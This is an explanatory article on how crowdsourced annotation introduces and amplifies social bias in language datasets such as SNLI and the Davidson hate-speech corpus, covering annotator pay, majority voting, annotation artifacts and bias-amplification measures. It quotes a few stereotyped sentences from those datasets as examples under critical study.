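# How crowdsourcing can amplify social bias in language datasets

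## How crowdsourced language datasets are made

In language technology research, crowdsourcing means splitting the work of building a dataset into small tasks and paying many people online a small sum for each task they complete. These crowdworkers write sentences, answer questions or label existing text. Researchers use some of the resulting datasets to train language models and others to test and compare them. Crowdworkers' habits, opinions and backgrounds influence the data they produce. Some of these influences are harmless, but others amount to a social bias, which is a systematic association or error that disadvantages or stereotypes a social group. A model trained on the data may pick up this bias.

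### A writing task: sentences about unseen photos

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) using Amazon Mechanical Turk, for years the best-known marketplace for crowdsourced work. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, is true (entailment), false (contradiction) or undetermined (neutral) given another sentence, the premise. As they describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, they wanted enough examples to train neural networks. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, while the main hand-labelled collections of the time held fewer than a thousand examples each.

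Besides size, another problem was that people could reasonably disagree about what two sentences refer to. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both report the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues addressed this by using photo captions as premises, which tied every pair to a single scene. Nearly all the captions came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions from an earlier crowdsourcing project, so crowd workers wrote SNLI's premises as well as its hypotheses.

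Workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo. Following instructions to use "only the caption and what you know about the world", they wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The instructions included examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field": "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Because workers wrote one sentence of each kind, the three labels are almost equally frequent. A page of frequently asked questions, expanded as the work went on, included warnings against tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions. About 2,500 people took part, and their sentences average about 8 words, compared with 14 for the original captions.

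To write a sentence that might be true, a worker has to add a detail that the caption leaves open. With no photo to consult, the worker relies on knowledge of the world, which here means their own idea of what such people usually do. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) suspected that this freedom encourages stereotyped answers, and the gender stereotypes they found in SNLI looked especially strong among the "might be true" sentences.

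Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label each of 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the corpus, which gave each pair five labels including the writer's. They had admitted only people with good approval records, but some early checkers still guessed at random, so they restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label, the one researchers treat as correct. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs. On 2%, no label reached three votes, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of their experiments. The gold label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of cases. The other nine-tenths of the corpus, some 513,000 pairs, have only the label the writer was aiming for.

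The voters judged only the logical relation between each sentence and the premise, so a sentence that insults the person in the caption passes if the voters agree on that relation. High agreement is therefore not evidence that a corpus is free of stereotypes.

A later corpus, MultiNLI, used a similar procedure with premises from nine sources of written and spoken English. Both corpora are still in use; for example, *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested large language models on them.

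### A labelling task: offensive tweets

SNLI's workers supplied both text and label, but workers in a labelling task only judge text that already exists. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) wanted to separate hate speech from language that is merely offensive. They took a list of terms from Hatebase, a website that collects words internet users regard as hate speech, and found 33,458 Twitter users who had used them. From those users' 85.4 million tweets, they drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term. Workers on CrowdFlower, another crowdsourcing platform, then sorted each tweet into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. They were given a definition of hate speech and told to consider context as well as words. Three or more workers judged each tweet, and it received a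 label only if a majority agreed.

Workers who label existing text can introduce bias by misreading it, even though they cannot add stereotypes to the text itself. They may misread some speakers more often than others. Researchers have studied this most closely for African American English (AAE), a dialect common among, but not limited to, African Americans. A worker who does not know the dialect may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult.

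The researchers' choice of tweets also affects the dataset. Every tweet in the Davidson sample contains a term from the list. For *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (2018), Founta, Djouvas and colleagues drew seven-eighths of their 80,000 tweets at random and picked the rest for a strongly negative tone and at least one offensive word.

### Pay, screening and the majority vote

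Mechanical Turk tasks typically paid a few cents, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, and customers, called requesters, owed nothing until they accepted the work. Founta and colleagues started at five cents for a batch of ten tweets, so the five judgments on each tweet cost two and a half cents. They used trial rounds on 300 tweets to adjust settings like these and to merge or drop labels that workers kept confusing, reducing the set from seven labels to four.

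Paying workers per item rewards speed. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that SNLI's writers used rules of thumb to produce sentences quickly. Davidson and colleagues suspected their labellers of skimming. One tweet labelled "hate speech", for example, contained a slur only because its author was protesting against a team name.

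Requesters screen workers to try to control quality. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with at least 500 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate, and similar thresholds are common. Workers whose answers are rejected lose the fee and, if it happens often, access to later work. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that this pressure leads workers to guess what the requester wants and suppress their own view. That may do little damage on a question of logic, but when the question is whether a tweet is offensive, workers with a minority opinion risk losing pay and future work by giving it.

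Screening also reduces the number of workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) estimated that datasets often have about one worker per 100 to 1,000 examples, with the work divided very unevenly. For MultiNLI, 387 people wrote more than 400,000 sentences, so one person's habits can recur thousands of times.

Munir and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice but object that it treats disagreement as noise. In the Davidson dataset, 76% of the tweets got a majority vote for "offensive", but only 53% got a unanimous one. For hate speech the figures are 5% and 1.3%, so roughly three-quarters of the "hate speech" labels had at least one dissenting vote. A model trained on gold labels receives the same signal whether all the annotators called a tweet offensive or only a majority did. For this reason, some researchers now keep disaggregated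 labels, which are each annotator's separate answers. Under some conditions, majority voting can also amplify an error that most workers share.

### Who does the work

Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. Its documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries, but The Next Web notes that this count was not recent. Better figures exist for Prolific, one of the platforms to which such work has moved. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report 101,954 active workers in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada. Among 408 workers who used ChatGPT weekly, they found that only 1% of submissions had been written with its help, so answers on Prolific still seem to come overwhelmingly from people.

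Kauffman (2026), who turned to the platform after a serious illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work attracted single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities who had few other options, and that it usually paid badly.

Demographic data on crowdworkers come mostly from individual studies, and the samples differ. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, the American Mechanical Turk sample of 837 people from December 2022 was 67% male, and 62% were aged 25 to 34. Among 200 American workers in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), nearly half were between 26 and 35, 46% were Democrats and 28% were Republicans. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) compared 83 Prolific participants with the US census and found them younger and more educated, with more Black and fewer Hispanic people. *Envisioning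 Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) used two small Prolific samples, one 40% female and the other 62%. Youth is the most consistent feature of these samples. Their make-up otherwise varies, and none of them describes the people who wrote SNLI.

When annotators label tweets, their dialect matters more than their age. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that people who do not speak African American English were over-represented on Mechanical Turk. Requesters cannot easily correct for this using standard records. According to *SCOOTER* (2025), the core data that researchers could export from Prolific in June 2025 included ethnicity, nationality and fluent languages, but not dialect.

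The job is also changing. Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people who produce labels to people who check a model's labels and tend to accept plausible ones.

### Annotation artifacts and social bias

An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from how people made a dataset and lets a model guess labels without doing the task. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of SNLI's artifacts to the instructions. The example about dogs changed "dogs" to "animals" and a field to "outdoors", and its "might be true" sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick". In the corpus, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailed sentences, while clauses of purpose and cause are typical of neutral ones. These patterns closely resemble the example, but the researchers did not rerun the task with a different example to see whether the patterns changed.

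The word "outdoors" helps predict a label without expressing a stereotype. A stereotype can also be present in a dataset without predicting a label. If workers described women as gossiping equally often in true, possible and false sentences, the word "gossip" would not help a model predict the label, but the dataset would still contain the stereotype. When a stereotype appears mostly under one label, as when most sentences about gossiping women are neutral, a model gains accuracy by relying on the word that carries the stereotype.

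Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts skew the distribution of a dataset without making any single example incorrect. One remedy might be to balance the artifacts across the labels so that they are no longer clues to the label, but this could leave every stereotyped sentence in place.

### Introducing, inheriting and amplifying a bias

A step in making a dataset introduces a bias if the material did not have that bias before, and amplifies a bias if it makes an existing one larger. A model inherits a bias if it shows about as much of it as its training data does. Suppose 70% of the captions that give a nurse's sex describe a woman, and workers writing about those nurses describe 90% of them as women. The writing step has amplified the association. If the captions had been evenly split, the writing step would have introduced it. A model trained on the workers' sentences inherits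 the bias if it answers "woman" 90% of the time, and amplifies it again if it answers "woman" 97% of the time.

To show that a step in making a dataset amplifies bias, a study needs the same measurement before and after that step, and published studies do not always have both. Rudinger and colleagues separate bias already in the captions from bias elicited by the writing task. The workers saw the captions but not the photos, so anything a sentence adds to its caption came from the worker or the instructions. This is good evidence that the writing added something. But Rudinger and colleagues also write of "amplifying" stereotypes, and their statistics measure the association between words in the captions and words in the workers' sentences. Without a matching figure for the captions alone, the study can't show whether the workers' sentences are more stereotyped than the captions.

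Attributing bias to crowdworkers in particular requires comparing them with other people doing the same task. The evidence on hate speech is mixed. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a study in which non-experts were more likely than experts to label text as abusive, while *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites one in which both groups showed similar biases.

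A tweet has no offensiveness score until someone gives it one, so there is often no "before" to compare labels against. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that tweets in AAE were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the Davidson data. They interpret the gap as bias, explicitly assuming that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. That assumption is reasonable for tweets in general but less secure for a sample in which every tweet contains a term from a hate speech list. A stronger test keeps the tweets the same and changes the labellers, or what the labellers know about the author.

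A model can be biased even when its labels are not. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* notes that a classifier could learn and amplify a chance link between dialect and abuse "even with perfect annotations".

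## How crowdsourcing could enlarge a social bias, in theory

A dataset can be more biased than most of the people who made it, and a model trained on that dataset can be more biased still. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen and how easily the effect can vanish or reverse.

### When a few people write most of the data

Suppose one of 100 writers produces 24% of a dataset's sentences and uses a stereotyped word in 10% of them, while the other 99 use it in 1% of theirs. These figures are invented except for the 24%, which is the share of a question-answering dataset that Geva and colleagues found one worker had written. In this example, the word appears in 0.24 × 10% + 0.76 × 1% = 3.2% of the sentences, and about three-quarters of its uses come from one person. If all 100 had written equal amounts, the rate would have been 1.1%, so the uneven division of work nearly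 triples it.

This works only because the busiest writer is also the one with the habit. If that person never used the word, the rate would fall to 0.8%. If the amount people write has nothing to do with their habits, uneven work leaves the expected rate unchanged but makes the actual rate less predictable, because fewer people's habits average out. When one of 100 writers produces 24% of the sentences and the rest share the remainder equally, the dataset is as exposed to individual quirks as if 16 equally busy people had written it. Recruiting thousands more writers would raise that number only to 17 if the busiest one kept the same share.

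Concentration therefore amplifies bias systematically only if prolific workers are more biased than the others. The nearest evidence concerns accuracy in labelling tasks. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) compared how much work workers did with how often they were right. In two of four datasets, busier workers were less accurate (correlations of about -0.38), and some of the busiest did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. In the other two, the correlation was close to zero.

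Ueda and colleagues also tried giving less weight to workers who answer often. On one of the datasets with a negative correlation, this raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 77% to 81% when each item had two labels, but by only about one point when each had eight. In simulations, the reweighting made results worse when frequent workers were at least as accurate as the rest. A requester usually can't tell which case applies without knowing the right answers. A worker's error rate also doesn't show whether the errors fall on a particular social group.

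### When a majority vote exaggerates the pool's leaning

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that workers are labelling harmless texts of a certain kind. Members of one group flag such a text as offensive 70% of the time, and members of another 30% of the time. If the first group makes up 75% of the annotator pool, a randomly chosen annotator flags the text 60% of the time, and a majority of five independent annotators flags it 68% of the time. With a balanced pool, both figures would be 50%. The unbalanced pool therefore raises the chance of an offensive label by 10 percentage points for a single annotator and by 18 for the majority-vote gold label. Adding voters increases the bias further. A majority flags the text 79% of the time with 15 voters and about 98% of the time with 101.

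One person's vote changes the result only when the others are tied. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis of voting. With five voters and evenly divided opinion, the other four tie 37.5% of the time, so a one-point rise in everyone's tendency to flag raises the chance of a majority flagging by about 5 × 0.375, or 1.9 points. When opinion is lopsided, ties are rare and the same rise moves the result by less than a point. With five voters, voting enlarges the rise when the flagging rate is between roughly 24% and 76%.

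Majority voting can shrink a gap between groups as well as widen it. Suppose annotators wrongly flag 20% of harmless tweets in one dialect and 10% in another. If five annotators vote independently on each tweet and the majority decides, the rates fall to 5.8% and 0.9%. The difference halves, from 10 points to about 5, but harmless tweets in the first dialect go from being twice as likely to be flagged to nearly seven times as likely. Whether this counts as amplification depends on whether one compares differences or ratios.

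Singer and colleagues measure bias by the demographic parity gap, the absolute difference between two groups in the share of items that get the positive label. They prove an upper limit on this gap after a majority vote. If all annotators are biased in the same direction by the same amount, the limit grows with the square root of the number of voters. They conclude that voting in small crowds accumulates bias rather than filtering it out, though the actual gap can be much smaller than the limit.

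They also prove that in large crowds the gap approaches whatever gap exists in the true labels, provided enough annotators are right more often than not. The share needed can be high. For example, if competent annotators are right at least 70% of the time and the others may always be wrong, more than 71% of the crowd must be competent. This result is consistent with the 98% above, because those texts were harmless and the average annotator flagged them 60% of the time, so a larger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong answer. The theorem doesn't apply to questions with no true answer, such as whether a joke is in bad taste, because there are no true labels to compare with.

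The example also assumes that annotators disagree about each text independently. If everyone flagged the same 60% of the texts and nobody flagged the other 40%, voting would change nothing. It would also change nothing if all five voters reacted to the same slur and always voted alike, because the result would be the same as with one voter. The effect also depends on the gap between the groups. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, members of the same pool would flag 52.5% of the texts on average, and voting would raise that to 54.7%.

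If the sensitive group is the minority, the vote errs in the other direction. With the proportions swapped, so that only a quarter of the pool flags with probability 0.7, the average falls to 40% and the vote to 32%. If the texts do insult that minority, voting discards some of the warnings. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most of the demographic groups it examined considered some items unsafe that the majority vote had labelled safe. Majority labels can also be a poor summary of the pool as a whole. In one emotion dataset, *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that the majority label for "disgust" agreed only weakly with 27 of the 82 annotators, after allowing for chance.

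Training a classifier can then push a bias to its extreme. If 68% of the texts are labeled "offensive" and the classifier can't tell them apart, it will be most accurate if it flags them all. It would also flag them all if it were trained on the individual votes, 60% of which are flags. In this example, majority voting raises the share of flags from 60% to 68%, and the classifier raises it to 100% by always choosing the most likely label.

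A classifier can amplify a bias in its training data or merely reproduce it. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine a dataset of women in healthcare with twice as many nurses as doctors, and photos that could show either. A model that always picks the more likely label labels all of these photos as nurses. A model that picks labels at random, in proportion to their frequency in the training data, labels two-thirds of them as nurses and leaves the bias unchanged. Some classifiers that fit their training data perfectly behave almost like the second model, even though they nominally choose the most likely label.

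The difference matters more when a model's labels are reused as training data. Taori and Hashimoto prove that if each round of training adds at most a certain amount of bias, the total never exceeds twice that amount when people supply half of the new labels, or ten times that amount when they supply a tenth.

### How writers tie words to labels

Real texts are rarely indistinguishable, because their words can be clues to the label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should make one label more likely than another. "Amazing" can appear in a scathing film review, so a competent reader looks at the whole sentence. The paper then shows how people who write examples break this rule.

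Gardner and colleagues model a writer who thinks of examples at random from an ideal, balanced set. Whenever a certain word turns up with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the idea with probability r and thinks again. Suppose the word is "gossiping", the labels are "true" and "might be true", and "true" is the "wrong" one. For each "gossiping" sentence the writer keeps under "might be true", they keep on average 1 - r under "true". The share of "gossiping" sentences labelled "might be true" is then 1/(2 - r), which is 50% when r = 0, 67% when r = 0.5, and approaches 100% as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues consider the model a reasonable approximation of what human bias does to a dataset, but they don't believe people literally think this way.

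Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce the skew, but it makes the skew easier for a statistician to detect and for a model to learn in training. If r is only 0.1, the share is 52.6%. Nobody could distinguish that from chance in 100 examples, but in 10,000 it is more than five standard errors from 50%.

Gardner and colleagues applied this kind of test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, the corpus of sentences written about photo captions, and found far more skewed words than earlier studies had. Many were ordinary words: "for" and "to" were associated with neutral sentences, and "there" and "near" with entailed ones. They then gave single words to ALBERT, a small language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 most weakly associated. The strongly associated words raised the model's probability for that label by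 8 to 15 percentage points. Neither analysis tested for stereotypes, and the effect on ALBERT may differ in full sentences because, as they acknowledge, a single word is an unusual input for such a model.

Hiring more writers reduces bias in a dataset if the writers' biases are unrelated, because one person's avoidance of a word offsets another's fondness for it. It doesn't reduce biases the writers share, for which Gardner and colleagues name societal bias and common instructions as two likely sources. A larger crowd should therefore remove one person's pet phrases more readily than a stereotype most of the crowd holds.

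However, a word can be skewed toward one label without the writer being biased. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too much. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" will predict a positive review without any fault in the annotation. Even "not" will predict a label unless negation is exactly as common in positive sentences as in negative ones, and an exact match is improbable. Eisenstein suggests asking instead whether changing the word ought to change the label. Swapping "delicious" for "disgusting" should change it, but swapping one actor's name for another's in a film review should not. This is a better test for social bias, because the problem with a classifier that relies on "she" is that the pronoun has no bearing on the answer. Someone must still decide which words are irrelevant, since this can't be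 determined from word counts.

Balancing the counts doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) construct a dataset of four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" negative. Every word appears equally often with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then misread "not very good". If the pairs were balanced too, a model could still memorise longer combinations, and if every combination were balanced, the model would have nothing left to learn from.

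### When a model overuses an easy clue

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure of amplification that most later work starts from. They studied models that label photos, so their results concern images, not text. For each activity, they took the sex shown doing it more often in the training data and calculated a bias score, the number of images showing that sex doing the activity divided by the number showing either a woman or a man doing it. They then calculated the same score from the model's predictions on new images. The amplification is the second score minus the first, averaged over activities.

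Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images of cooking but only 16% in the model's predictions. Women's share therefore rose from about 0.66 to 0.84, an amplification of 0.18. This was an extreme case, as the average across 212 activities was 0.05, and fewer than half of them showed any amplification. The average across 66 kinds of object in a second collection, COCO, was 0.036. Averages were higher for the activities (0.07) and objects (0.08) that were heavily skewed to begin with.

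Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. It tracks only the group associated with an activity, so with three or more groups it can miss changes in the others. It also ignores how common each group is overall. In COCO, 56% of the people pictured with ovens are men, so the measure counts ovens as associated with men. But men make up 71% of the people in the collection overall, so ovens are in fact associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the measure recorded a fall in bias.

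The third fault is that the measure doesn't show which prediction went wrong. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model mistook women near keyboards for men, not because it predicted extra keyboards next to men. Wang and Russakovsky therefore measure separately how far a person's group distorts the predicted activity or object and how far the activity or object distorts the predicted group. In both cases they compare the predictions with the correct labels and count a change as amplification only if it strengthens a correlation already in the data.

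They also found that much of the original effect on COCO came from the model's cut-off for labelling someone a man. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men when the true figure was 71.2%. When they adjusted the cut-off to match the true proportion, amplification on Zhao and colleagues' measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. An average amplification score may therefore reflect a badly set cut-off more than anything the model has learned about men and women, though this result doesn't rule out real amplification.

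In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues tested when models amplify bias, using artificial groups they could control. They inverted some of the images, treated the inverted ones as a group, and varied how strongly inversion correlated with the correct label. Models amplified the correlation when it was partial, but not when it was absent or when it was already perfect and could not get stronger.

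Amplification depended most on whether the group or the label was easier to recognise. Inversion, which marked the group, is easy to spot, and early in training the models relied on it heavily and amplified the bias. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the group was hard to recognise and the label easy, models early in training reduced the bias. Amplification was lowest in medium-sized models, and it declined with more training data once the dataset was past a certain size. All of these tasks had two labels and two groups. If the pattern carries over to text, the risk is greatest where signs of a group are obvious, such as pronouns or dialect spellings, and the judgment is difficult, such as whether a remark is hateful.

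Researchers define amplification differently. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compare the error gap between two groups when one model is trained on both with the gap when each group has its own model. They say bias is amplified if the shared model has the larger gap. In their simplified mathematical models, this can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading clue, so balancing a dataset would not necessarily prevent it. Newer measures are not always improvements. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) points out that one of them cannot distinguish an increase in bias from a decrease.

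Language poses a more basic difficulty, because a sentence with a gap often has no correct completion to compare a model's answer with. Wang and Russakovsky tested a fill-in-the-blank version of BERT, an early language model, on pronouns and occupations. Its answers amplified bias by 0.14 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she", but reduced it by 0.13 when measured against the actual share of men and women in American jobs.

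## Stereotypes and label clues in text that crowdworkers wrote

Researchers can look for workers' habits by analysing a finished dataset, and they have done this most thoroughly with SNLI. Its workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was false. Some researchers looked for wording that reveals the label, and others for stereotypes. The two overlap, because a word for a social group can also be a clue to the label.

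### Guessing the label from half of the example

Nobody should be able to tell whether a sentence follows from a caption without reading the caption. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis, the sentence the worker had written, and looked at its single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test sentences correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, whose premises are more varied, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

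Word counts suggest how the crowdworkers wrote each kind of sentence. To write a true sentence, many made the caption vaguer. For example, they changed a guitar to an "instrument", an exact number to "some" or "at least", and a man or woman to a "person". To write a sentence that might be true, they added a detail, such as an adjective or a purpose. To write a false one, they often used a negative word like "nobody" or chose an activity that rules out most others, such as sleeping. Cats are common in the false sentences, probably because the photos show so many dogs.

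One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The writer's true sentence was that at least three people are on the dock, and the false one was that the woman is not taking money. The sentence that might be true was that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The caption doesn't mention a family, so the writer added that idea.

Length is also a clue. Neutral sentences have a median of nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some writers apparently just deleted words from the caption, since 8.8% of entailed sentences contain only words found in it, compared with 0.2% of the others. No single word accounts for much of the classifier's success. The five words most typical of SNLI's contradictions each appear in at most 3.2% of them.

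In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same check on ten datasets using a neural network. Its accuracy was 69% on SNLI and 55% on MultiNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common label. All 52 uses of "Nobody" that they counted in SNLI were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". They point out that the task didn't guide workers towards less obvious sentences or reward them for writing any.

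Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in only two of the ten datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. In five others, they only judged sentences that came from rules, programs or existing text. Researchers converted the remaining three from older datasets. The network was twice as accurate as always guessing the most common label on SNLI, and more than 50% more accurate on MultiNLI. On the other eight datasets, it was at most about a third more accurate, and on four of those it was no better.

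This seems to implicate the writing task, but the datasets differ in other ways. SNLI and MultiNLI are far larger than most of the others, so the network had more examples from which to learn their clues. Their labels are also evenly balanced, which leaves more room for improvement. On one of the converted datasets, whose hypotheses came from templates, the network gained 21 percentage points, about as much as on MultiNLI. Poliak and colleagues attribute some of that gain to general knowledge, because without reading any premise, a model can tell that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

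Of the ten datasets, the closest match to SNLI is one based on the same photo captions, in which the hypotheses are simplified captions. On that dataset, the network did no better than always guessing the most common label. This supports the view that SNLI's writers created its clues, although the matching dataset has only about 10,000 examples.

Researchers still test whether a model can predict the label from the hypothesis alone. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) reached 72% on SNLI this way with BERT and applied the same test to sentences written by language models. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

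### Whether models rely on the clues

A clue in the data does harm only if models use it. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into an "easy" set, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" set, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models of the time scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy set and 72.7% on its hard set. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. However, the hard examples may also be harder for someone who reads both sentences.

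In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly. They took 300 SNLI examples that simpler models had labelled correctly, most likely with the help of clues, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is false. They rewrote the premise to put her on the ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer as before.

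RoBERTa, a language model trained on SNLI, was right at least 76% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time when a neutral sentence became an entailed one. This exception matters for stereotypes because writers had the most freedom to add their own ideas in neutral sentences.

Later results are mixed. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such clues depends on the task and the data. In *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues found that a RoBERTa model trained for natural language inference was still considerably less accurate on SNLI's hard examples than on its easy ones.

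In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found a related pattern in newer language models. The models do better when the verb in an entailed hypothesis is more common than the verb in its premise. LLaMA-3-8B scored 12 points lower on examples that broke this pattern, and 23 points lower after further training on inference data. The pattern isn't purely an artifact, since general words such as "talk" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "whisper", and whispering entails talking.

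### Measuring which words go together

Rudinger and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to look for stereotypes in SNLI. PMI compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. For words a and b, PMI is log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], where P(a, b) is the probability of finding both.

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 sentence pairs. "Women" appears in 10,000 of the premises, "gossip" appears in 50 of the hypotheses, and 40 pairs have both. If the words were unrelated, a tenth of the 50 "gossip" sentences, or five, would have "women" in the premise. The actual number is eight times as large, so the PMI is log(0.0004 / (0.1 × 0.0005)) = log 8, or about 2.1 using natural logarithms. A PMI of zero means no association, and a negative one means that the words avoid each other. (Rudinger and colleagues counted pairs of words rather than pairs of sentences,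 but the reasoning is the same.)

PMI favours rare words. In this example, a misspelling that appeared only five times, always with "women" in the premise, would score log 10 and rank above "gossip". In SNLI itself, "wemon" is one of the top five words for "women". To limit this, Rudinger and colleagues ignored pairs of words that occurred together fewer than five times. They also tested whether each association was stronger than chance would explain, correcting for the number of pairs tested. "Hairdresser", "receptionist" and "widow" are all among the top five words for "woman", but only "hairdresser" passed the test.

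They paired premise words with hypothesis words to study what SNLI's writers had contributed. The premises are captions, so counting both words there would have measured the caption writers' habits. SNLI's writers wrote the hypotheses, although they may have copied some words from the captions. The code Rudinger and May released for the study has an option to exclude hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

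### The stereotypes in SNLI

The clearest patterns concerned gender. For each label, the table lists some of the words that Rudinger and colleagues found most strongly associated with four caption words. All of these associations passed the significance test.

| Word in the caption | True sentences | Sentences that might be true | False sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | scarves, ladies, females | actresses, gossip, husbands, bridesmaids | bikinis, dresses, men |
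| men | guys, cowboys, workers, computers | thieves, engineers, reminisce | motel |
| girls | cheerleaders, children, dance | slumber, gymnasts, bikinis, selfies | boys, dolls |
| boys | males, kids, fighting, play | brothers, twins, league, recess | girls, sisters, homework |

Rudinger and colleagues considered the stereotypes especially strong among the neutral sentences. The table supports this for women. Two of the three words under "true" are other words for women, whereas the neutral sentences mention gossip and husbands. The likely reason is that writers could invent details for neutral sentences and drew on stereotypes to do so. The contrast is weaker for men, since "workers" and "computers" are typical of true sentences. Rudinger and colleagues judged this by reading the lists and didn't calculate a stereotype score for each label.

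Stereotypes can be harmful even in neutral sentences, where the label means only that the sentence may or may not be true. When one caption described Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, a worker wrote that they were terrorists, and the corpus includes this as a statement that might be true. Rudinger and colleagues also worry that a model might treat neutral statements as equally likely to be true or false, which would most harm groups subject to hostile stereotypes.

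The associations with age were partly about gender too. "Knits" was typical of sentences about old women, and "salon" of sentences about young women. "Ferret" was among the words most typical of sentences about old men. Each photo has five captions, and each caption normally led to three new sentences, so a single photo of an old man with a ferret could have produced fifteen sentences. The significance test treats such sentences as independent, which makes some associations look better supported than they are.

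Stereotypes about race, ethnicity and nationality were less prominent in the results. Sentences about Asian men mentioned rice and shrimp unusually often, and "Asian" in a caption was associated with "oriental", a word many people find offensive. "African" was associated with "pots" and "village". Rudinger and colleagues caution that the weaker results don't show that these stereotypes are weaker. Gender is easy to see in photos, so captions mention it often, while many ethnic terms may be too rare for the method to detect much.

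The bias in some sentences is clear without statistics. Asked for a false sentence about a caption describing an African American man looking at butchered meat, one worker wrote that a black man was in jail. Other sentences contained slurs or insults about women's clothing. Rudinger and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the workers' anonymity, their political views and a lack of awareness of the consequences. A reviewer of the study thought some workers might have taken the request for a false sentence as an invitation to be outrageous. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

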